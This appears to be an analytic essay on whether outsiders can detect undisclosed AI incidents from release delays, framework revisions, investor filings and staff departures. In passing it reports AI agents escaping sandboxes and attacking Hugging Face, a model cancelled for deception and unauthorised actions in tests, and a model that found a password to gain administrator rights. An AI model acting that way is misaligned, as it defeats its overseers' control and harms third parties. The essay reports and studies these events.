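The Chinese developer DeepSeek never announced a date for R2, the expected successor to its R1 model, but Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company had planned to release it by early May. In August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had run into persistent technical problems while trying to train the model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek did not release R2 that year. Outsiders knew of the target date only through journalists' sources, and the explanation for the delay later came from similar sources.

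Governments can also take a model off the market. US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic restored it with a filter that blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. The filter suggests that officials were worried about what the model could do, and they could have had that worry even if nothing had gone wrong inside Anthropic. Someone who saw only that a leading model had disappeared might well have suspected an incident, but on this account they would have been mistaken.

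Users could see why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter people excessively. Users posted examples of it praising hopeless business plans and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

In its later analysis, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measured results looked good. Users could see the fault themselves, but they learned of the testers' doubts only because OpenAI published them.

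### How often a delay pointed to an incident

| Model | Planned date | What happened | Stated cause | Cause later established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Already released, 25 April 2025 | Withdrawn from 28 April 2025 | Excessive flattery | The same, traced to changes in training |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April, then June 2025 (leaked) | Not released in 2025 | None official | Weak performance, according to press reports |
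| DeepSeek R2 | May 2025 (leaked) | Not released in 2025 | None official | Trouble training on Huawei chips, according to press reports |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Mid-July 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | More safety tests | Nothing further |
| Fable 5 | Already released | Offline for 18 days in June 2026 | US export controls | Nothing further |
| GPT-6 Astra | None public | Released 3 September 2026, some weeks late | Possible critical hacking abilities | Also the pause after the Hugging Face attack |
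| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 (public only once cancelled) | Cancelled 28 September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Nothing further |

None of these seven cases led outsiders to an incident they didn't already know about. The Hugging Face attack helped delay GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack before it announced the slowdown. GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in testing, but the public learned of this and of the model's cancellation at the same time.

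Seven cases are too few to show that delays are useless as a signal. Even if undisclosed incidents caused 35% of all delays, a random sample of seven would include none of those delays about one time in twenty. With the 5% base rate used earlier, that 35% share would give a likelihood ratio of about 10. If an undisclosed incident had caused one of the seven delays, the estimated ratio would be about 3.

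The sample is also not random. Four of the seven cases come from OpenAI, and all seven involve models famous enough for journalists to follow. Four date from 2025, before agents were breaking out of sandboxes as they did in 2026, so the sample may understate how often incidents delay releases now. The last column lists only the causes that became known. An incident could have contributed to any of these delays without outsiders finding out, particularly where the explanation comes only from the company or from anonymous sources.

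Delays have many ordinary causes, so a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems a reasonable guess for one that the company hasn't explained. That would raise a 5% probability of a severe incident to between 10% and 14%. The ratio should be lower if the company gives a specific reason that others can check, such as a government order. It should also be lower if the planned date was only a rumour, because there may have been no delay.

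### Whether an unexplained withdrawal is stronger evidence

Outsiders can detect a withdrawal without knowing a planned date, because customers notice at once that the model has gone. Withdrawing a model also interrupts paying customers' work, so a company is unlikely to do it casually. The model had already passed the company's checks before release, so something must have changed since then. Developers do retire old models on a published schedule, so only unscheduled withdrawals should count as a signal.

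However, a company may delay or withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to an internal incident. A legal restriction caused one of the two withdrawals in the table, and a fault that millions of users could see caused the other. Many internal incidents also give a company little reason to withdraw anything. The agent that escaped in September was still in training, and OpenAI left its public products running. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had removed its safeguards for the test. A company in that position can repair the test environment without changing the public version.

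A withdrawal would be more suspicious if the company didn't explain it. A company that pulled a popular model for an innocent reason, such as a government order or a known fault, would normally say so quickly to reassure its customers. It may stay silent, however, if it isn't allowed to discuss the order or wants to fix a security flaw before describing it. Companies have less need to explain a delay, particularly if they never announced a release date.

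An unexplained withdrawal is therefore probably stronger evidence of an incident than an unexplained delay, but it would reveal few incidents. Suppose that an unexplained withdrawal occurs in 2% of quarters with a severe undisclosed incident and in 0.2% of quarters without one. These figures are invented, because neither withdrawal in the table was unexplained. The likelihood ratio would be 10, which would raise a 5% probability of an incident to about 34%. But 98% of quarters with an incident would have no such withdrawal, so its absence would be very weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

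## Changes to safety frameworks and statements in company filings

When a company edits a published document, outsiders can compare the old and new wording and see roughly when it changed, whereas they usually have to guess whether a model is late. The most closely watched documents are safety frameworks, in which developers say which model capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Securities filings, the reports that companies must give investors, are also worth comparing because a company can be liable for misstatements in them.

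### How to read a change

An observer can date a change to a document by saving each version and comparing it with the previous one. Working out what the company knew at that date is harder, because the evidence is limited to what else the company had published by then and anything it admitted later.

After an incident, a company might add a missing safeguard to its framework or drop a rule that it had found it could not keep. Something like the second case happened on a small scale at Anthropic in October 2024. The company reviewed its first year under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found that it had missed a three-month deadline for one round of model tests by three days. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. This and a few similar lapses were breaches of procedure rather than incidents, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk.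 Comparing the two versions of the policy would have shown only that the deadline had doubled. Outsiders know that the company missed it because Anthropic said so when it published the revision.

Revisions are also common. Anthropic published eight between October 2024 and July 2026, and they fall in six of the first twelve full quarters after the policy appeared. A signal that appears in half of all quarters can't have a likelihood ratio much above 2, so it could raise a 5% probability of an incident to just under 10% at most. A revision alone is therefore very weak evidence of an incident, and an observer has to look at what changed.

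### Who keeps track

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. It also checked the promises that sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and reported that most had not fully kept them (The Midas Project, 2025).

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two of Watchtower's findings. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

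The other finding concerns Google, which promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days.

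Other trackers are broader but less detailed. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 9,467 provisions on 59 AI platforms. Much of its raw output has nothing to do with safety. For example, one recent entry, labelled "high", records that xAI had changed its name to SpaceXSI in its terms of service. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies, which helps an observer see whether a change is unique to one developer.

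Watchtower's findings concern whether companies followed their own rules. Neither the xAI case nor the Google case revealed a hidden incident, and an outsider could notice both without suspecting one.

### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if the model's risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped the four-step score and kept two capability levels, "high" and "critical". OpenAI could deploy a "high" model if it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

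OpenAI published a list of the changes, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list did not mention a dropped requirement to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). A company's own summary may be incomplete, so observers need to compare the full texts.

OpenAI's rewrite of its safety framework is weak evidence of an incident, because other motives could explain it. The clause about competitors shows that OpenAI was thinking about competition. The company also expected its models to reach the "high" level soon. Two months earlier, it had warned that they were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it had good reason to settle the rules for models at that level. No incident that would explain the rewrite has come to light.

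### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The new framework led to a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company classified as "high" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. It alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

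The complaint relied on two public documents, the framework and the model's safety report. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that indirect tests and the company's own experts had found no such ability. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

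The critics were not persuaded. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the highest scores of any model on tests of autonomous work. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Whoever is right about the wording, the complaint identified a possible breach without estimating base rates or likelihood ratios. Anyone could check the claim, and OpenAI had to respond to its substance. But a company can break its own framework without having an incident, or have a serious incident while fully complying with it.

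### Anthropic's footnote on insider threats

The ASL-3 Security Standard is Anthropic's set of protections against the theft of model weights, including theft by employees. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that says which employees the standard covers. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while version 2.2 (2025) excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 defined a sophisticated insider as one who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

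Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared the protections because it expected its coming models to need them. Until then, a promise to stop nearly all insiders had placed little burden on the company. Once a model needed the standard, Anthropic had to either show that it met every criterion or restrict the model's deployment.

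Anthropic explained the change differently. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a public model into answering than to steal a model, and that few employees could steal one. For models that could automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the models themselves.

Both explanations are more plausible than a hidden theft. If an employee had tried to steal a model, Anthropic would have had more reason to strengthen the rule or leave it alone than to publicize the gap. The change does suggest that Anthropic wasn't confident it could stop an employee who had access, which is a reason to assume a slightly higher base rate of insider theft, but it doesn't show that a theft had happened.

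### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company had promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if the model being trained was at least as capable as one that required that standard. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), instead recommends safety measures for the whole industry and adds that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

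Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic falls short of their standard. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

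In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In support of the first point, Anthropic had already written on 10 February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior researcher.

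Gallagher quotes a franker account from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that the systems had them could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors carried on. He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

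Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Competition affects all four companies, so it explains the pattern better than four separate hidden incidents would.

The timing of the policy revisions doesn't match the incidents that Anthropic later disclosed either. The earliest of the three incidents it found in July 2026 took place in April, two months after the rewrite. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the months before it knew of these incidents. The latest version took effect on 8 July, two weeks before the company began searching its records, and was still current on 2 December.

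A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable for a change that the company explains and its competitors also make. That would raise a 5% probability of an incident to 7% at most. If only one company suddenly weakened a rule on security or monitoring and gave no reason, a ratio of 3 might be fair, about the same as for an unexplained delay. None of the cases here fits that description.

The rewrite also affects what outsiders can learn in future. Under the old policy, a pause could have indicated that a model had crossed a threshold, but Anthropic no longer has to pause when one does. In version 2.1, Anthropic also promised to periodically publish information about internal reports that it had broken its policy. In the governance section of version 3.0, it promises to tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may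 provide public notice".

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports must cover models that the company uses only in-house if those models pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Observers can compare successive reports, just as they can compare successive policies.

### What SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, which sets the incident-reporting deadlines described earlier, also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

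Under this rule, a missing explanation is more significant. Before 2026, a company could weaken its framework without comment and break no law. A large developer that does so now and hasn't explained the change after 30 days may be breaking the law, and a regulator can ask why. When a company does give a reason, outsiders have a dated statement to check against whatever emerges later.

If OpenAI thought its framework was ambiguous, it could have used this procedure to change the wording and publish its reasons before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticised OpenAI for neither admitting that it had departed from the framework nor updating it first.

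The statute doesn't define a material modification, so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies. A justification can also be true but incomplete. A company that rewrites its monitoring rules after an incident could truthfully write that it wanted to reflect current practice, and the statute doesn't require it to mention the incident.

Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Anthropic explained its February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy in detail, but may not have been legally required to, because that policy is voluntary. An observer should therefore archive both documents.

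### How often filings mention an incident

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. If companies also described their AI incidents in these filings, the filings would be a good place to look for incidents not disclosed elsewhere. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how often companies' filings described AI incidents that were already public.

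The study started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports. It could match 307 of these to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, it searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure found.

| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents | Share |
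|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved. The few specific disclosures mostly concerned incidents that had cost the company a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its robotaxi business. To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the other incidents and found none.

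The researchers stress that the companies did not necessarily break any rule, because no US law required them to report AI incidents to investors. But listed companies must report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. If an AI agent caused such an incident at Alphabet or Meta, that form might be the first public sign of it.

The results probably overstate how often filings would reveal an undisclosed incident. A company reveals little by describing an event that newspapers have already covered, yet companies rarely describe even those events. The sample also excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A filing that doesn't mention an incident is therefore almost no evidence that none occurred. If 1.3% of incidents lead to a specific disclosure, finding no disclosure only lowers a 5% probability of an incident to 4.9%.

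A change in a filing's general risk warnings might be a clue to an undisclosed incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared filings before and after 1,901 incidents. In 1,049 cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and in 99 of those (9%) it did so by its next regular filing. Only about 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise an existing warning to refer to the incident.

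That 9% is hard to interpret because many companies have been adding AI warnings anyway. The share of companies that mention AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), and many of the warnings were generic. If a company adds a paragraph about AI agents, its lawyers are probably responding to what other companies have written.

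### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic came under the same scrutiny when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the first version played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The amendments dealt with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote eight days later that it had met the threshold.

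Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. A day after publishing it, Anthropic stated that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An outsider who compared the two might have suspected that something had happened inside the company that week, but Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

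Expected capabilities and securities law adequately explain this change. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to tell investors about such a forecast. The statement is better evidence of how often incidents occur than of whether a particular one has occurred, because a developer whose models do more of its research gives them more opportunities to cause incidents.

The same amendment contained more direct evidence, a disclosure that a model had found a password and used it to gain administrator rights. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, compared the two versions and highlighted this passage. In the most widespread edit, a trivial one, Anthropic had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in much of the document, after a presidential order told federal agencies to use the new term. Readers comparing the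 versions had to sort through these substitutions, but they did not have to infer the password incident because Anthropic described it.

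## Clusters of staff departures

When several safety researchers leave a developer within a few weeks, outsiders often suspect that the researchers know something the public doesn't. An employee may have read the logs of an incident and can resign without anyone's approval, whereas executives and lawyers closely review a prospectus. The reasons that emerged for the best-known departures since 2023 were mostly disputes over priorities, better offers and reorganisations.

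### How an incident could make people leave

Employees may resign in protest if managers hide or ignore an incident. Managers may also blame the person responsible for security and force them out. Responding to an incident can take months of reading logs and rebuilding test environments, and some of the people who do this work may leave exhausted when it ends. A company may also dismiss employees who objected, particularly if they did so to outsiders.

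Dismissals are especially hard to interpret because the company and the former employee usually describe them differently. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three argued in a published letter to OpenAI's leadership that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI had paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

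Staff may also leave at different times after an incident. Some may resign in protest within days, those blamed may leave only after an investigation, and others may leave from exhaustion half a year later. Even a severe incident may therefore lead to departures spread over months instead of a cluster.

### Why the date of a departure is a poor guide

The public usually learns of a departure well after the employee decided on it. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported on 9 July that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. Anyone looking for a cause in the news of late July would find only events that came after the decision.

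Share vesting also affects when employees leave. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee owns them only after a fixed time. At Anthropic, the first shares vest after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An employee who becomes alarmed in the fourth month has a strong reason to wait until the shares vest, and people hired together will tend to leave together.

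Rivals also recruit constantly. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, while others move for computing power or more influence over what gets built. Such moves often come in groups. In one week of January 2026, several key employees left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) treated the departures as a sign of how fierce the competition for talent had become.

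Reorganisations can remove several people's jobs or managers at once. In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, all seven moved to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned five months later.

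### How often clusters happen by chance

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's safety team has 60 people and that 20% of them leave each year, with the company replacing those who go. On average, one person leaves each month. If people decide independently, the number who leave in a month follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events are independent and happen at a steady average rate. With an average of one, the probability that exactly k people leave is

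e⁻¹ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. This gives 36.8% for nobody, 36.8% for one person, 18.4% for two and 6.1% for three. Four or more people therefore leave in only 1.9% of months.

Four departures would be surprising in a given month at a given company. But five such companies provide 60 company-months a year, and the probability of four or more departures in at least one of those company-months is 1 − 0.981⁶⁰, or about 68%. Chance alone would therefore produce a cluster in most years, and journalists would probably write about it.

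Real turnover figures are scarce. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly turnover is about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%, so the assumed 20% is realistic for OpenAI and Meta but too high for the other two. These figures cover whole companies, and turnover on safety teams can be very different. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months leading up to August 2024.

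The result is very sensitive to this rate. The table keeps the team at 60 people and varies only the turnover.

| Yearly turnover | Average departures a month | Chance of four or more in a given month | Chance of at least one such month across five companies in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.9% | 68% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 24% | Almost 100% |

Colleagues start companies together, follow a manager to a rival or lose their jobs in the same reorganisation, so the assumption that people decide independently is also wrong. If people in the 20% example always left in pairs, four or more would leave in 9% of months instead of 1.9%.

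This makes a cluster much weaker evidence of an incident. Suppose four or more people leave in 20% of the months that follow a severe incident, another invented figure. If that many leave in 1.9% of ordinary months, the likelihood ratio is about 10, and a cluster raises a 5% probability of an incident to 36%. If that many leave in 9% of ordinary months, the ratio is only 2.2, and the probability rises to 10%.

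### The false alarm of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying without examples that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had led the push to remove him. Sutskever also jointly led the team that worked on controlling future superhuman AI, so many people inferred that he had seen something dangerous at OpenAI, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke online.

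Three senior researchers, including Aleksander Madry, who led the evaluation of AI risks, resigned from OpenAI the day after the board removed Sam Altman, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023). They left because of Altman's removal and came back when he did, but an outsider who knew only Madry's job might have taken his resignation as a warning about a model. Hundreds of other employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, which it did within days.

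The rumours continued anyway. On 22 November, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, and linked the letter to a project called Q*. The Verge then reported that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Sam Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. This is the best available evidence that no hidden safety event caused the dismissal.

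The Decoder wrote that the review had cleared Altman, but OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check what the lawyers asked or how they weighed the answers. The review examined why the board acted, which is a narrower question than whether anything had gone wrong with OpenAI's safety procedures. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about those procedures. If that is true, the people who suspected a safety problem were partly right, but the problem was that the board had been misinformed. No dangerous model or discovery has come to light.

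### People who gave a reason

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned within days. Sutskever said he was leaving for a project of his own and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Goldman adds that OpenAI had failed to give their team the computing power it had promised. Goldman also reports that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left the same month, suggested the company was creating divisions among people who raised concerns.

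Fortune (2024) noted that the two departures came after months of speculation about Altman's dismissal. But the people who left complained about priorities, resources and trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that the company was fairly close to building human-level AI but wasn't ready for it, and that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks felt a "chilling effect". He suspected that others who had left agreed with him, though he couldn't speak for all of them.

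Some departing staff simply moved to competitors. John Schulman, who led alignment work, went to Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November and later joined Thinking Machines, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Lists of that year's safety departures also often included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who did not resign. OpenAI dismissed them for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

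Aschenbrenner is a partial exception to the pattern, because he later alluded to a security breach that OpenAI had not made public. Outsiders learned of the breach from him and other insiders, and could not have inferred it from his departure. No hidden model failure has emerged as the cause of the other 2024 departures.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after only four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. On 8 September 2026 he said that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next morning.

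Giving up that money makes it easier to believe that Coxon was sincere, but he was not alleging a hidden incident. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later, and he pointed to the summer's hacking incidents, which were already public. Some colleagues who stayed agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. When two people agree about the danger and only one resigns, the resignation mostly reflects their different views of what an individual should do about it.

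David Robinson would have been better placed to know about incidents. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he blamed a culture that rushed from one launch to the next and argued that AI companies needed layered safeguards like those at nuclear power plants. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". His main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed more than two months earlier.

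Robinson's case shows that a departure over policy can also involve an incident. He objected to how OpenAI worked, and an incident was part of his evidence. Still, his resignation gave more reason to expect further incidents at the company than to suspect a particular undisclosed one.

### People who gave none

About a dozen people left Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026, including two of its co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba. Both posted friendly farewells, but Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew (2026). Tech Brew acknowledged that turnover is normal at large technology companies, but concluded that so many prominent exits from AI companies in a short time pointed to a wider ethical problem. There is no publicly known internal incident that would explain the xAI departures. A founder's farewell is a poor source, because someone who has fallen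 out with a company may have financial reasons to part politely.

OpenAI's departures in the summer of 2026 are a better test because a severe incident was under way at the time. The table shows the two sequences side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Departures and reorganisation | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An internal team sees models reaching the internet from their sandbox |
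| June | | An alert does not stop the evaluation |
| 7 July | Achiam tells colleagues he is leaving | |
| 9 July | | The attack begins |
| 10 July | *Wired* reports the exit of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | |
| 13 July | | The attack ends |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August | The press reports that the head of ethics has left | |

Achiam announced his departure before the attack started and gave no single reason, according to Ainauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, so the news about Heidecke broke on its second day, when OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. Neither man can have been reacting to the attack itself. Another Fortune article (2026) puts Heidecke's departure a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the incident, though only 11 days passed between *Wired*'s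 report of his exit and OpenAI's disclosure. Mentioning the departure and the incident together could lead readers to assume they are connected.

An earlier stage of the same incident could have contributed to the resignation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that some OpenAI staff knew in late May that models were getting out of their sandbox. A resignation in early July would fit a dispute over the company's response, but nobody has produced evidence of such a dispute. The reorganisation is a simpler explanation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president, the second time in less than two years that it had put safety under a research leader.

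An outsider who concluded in mid-July that something had gone badly wrong at OpenAI would have been right, but possibly by luck. Gizmodo joked at the time that "a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving", and noted that there was no direct evidence for a darker interpretation of Heidecke's exit.

The wider run of departures had many causes. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI between January and mid-August 2026. Three of them announced their departures in April, before staff are known to have noticed the escapes. Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive, stepped down after a diagnosis of chronic illness, and Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, left to start something new. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to preparations to sell shares to the public, and one of its sources called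 them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

Even the facts of a reorganisation can be uncertain. In August the *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, though nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled areas such as biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the change came weeks after the attack, but that the timing doesn't prove a connection.

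When people leave several developers at once, a common cause such as the market for talent becomes more likely, and an incident at any one developer becomes less likely. *The Lab Vibepocalypse*, a newsletter article from that August, lists departures from both OpenAI and Google, including those of the prominent engineers Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had left Google to start a company. It speculates about what the people who left knew, but concedes that "happy people leave great companies".

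### What leavers are not allowed to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and forbade them to reveal that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

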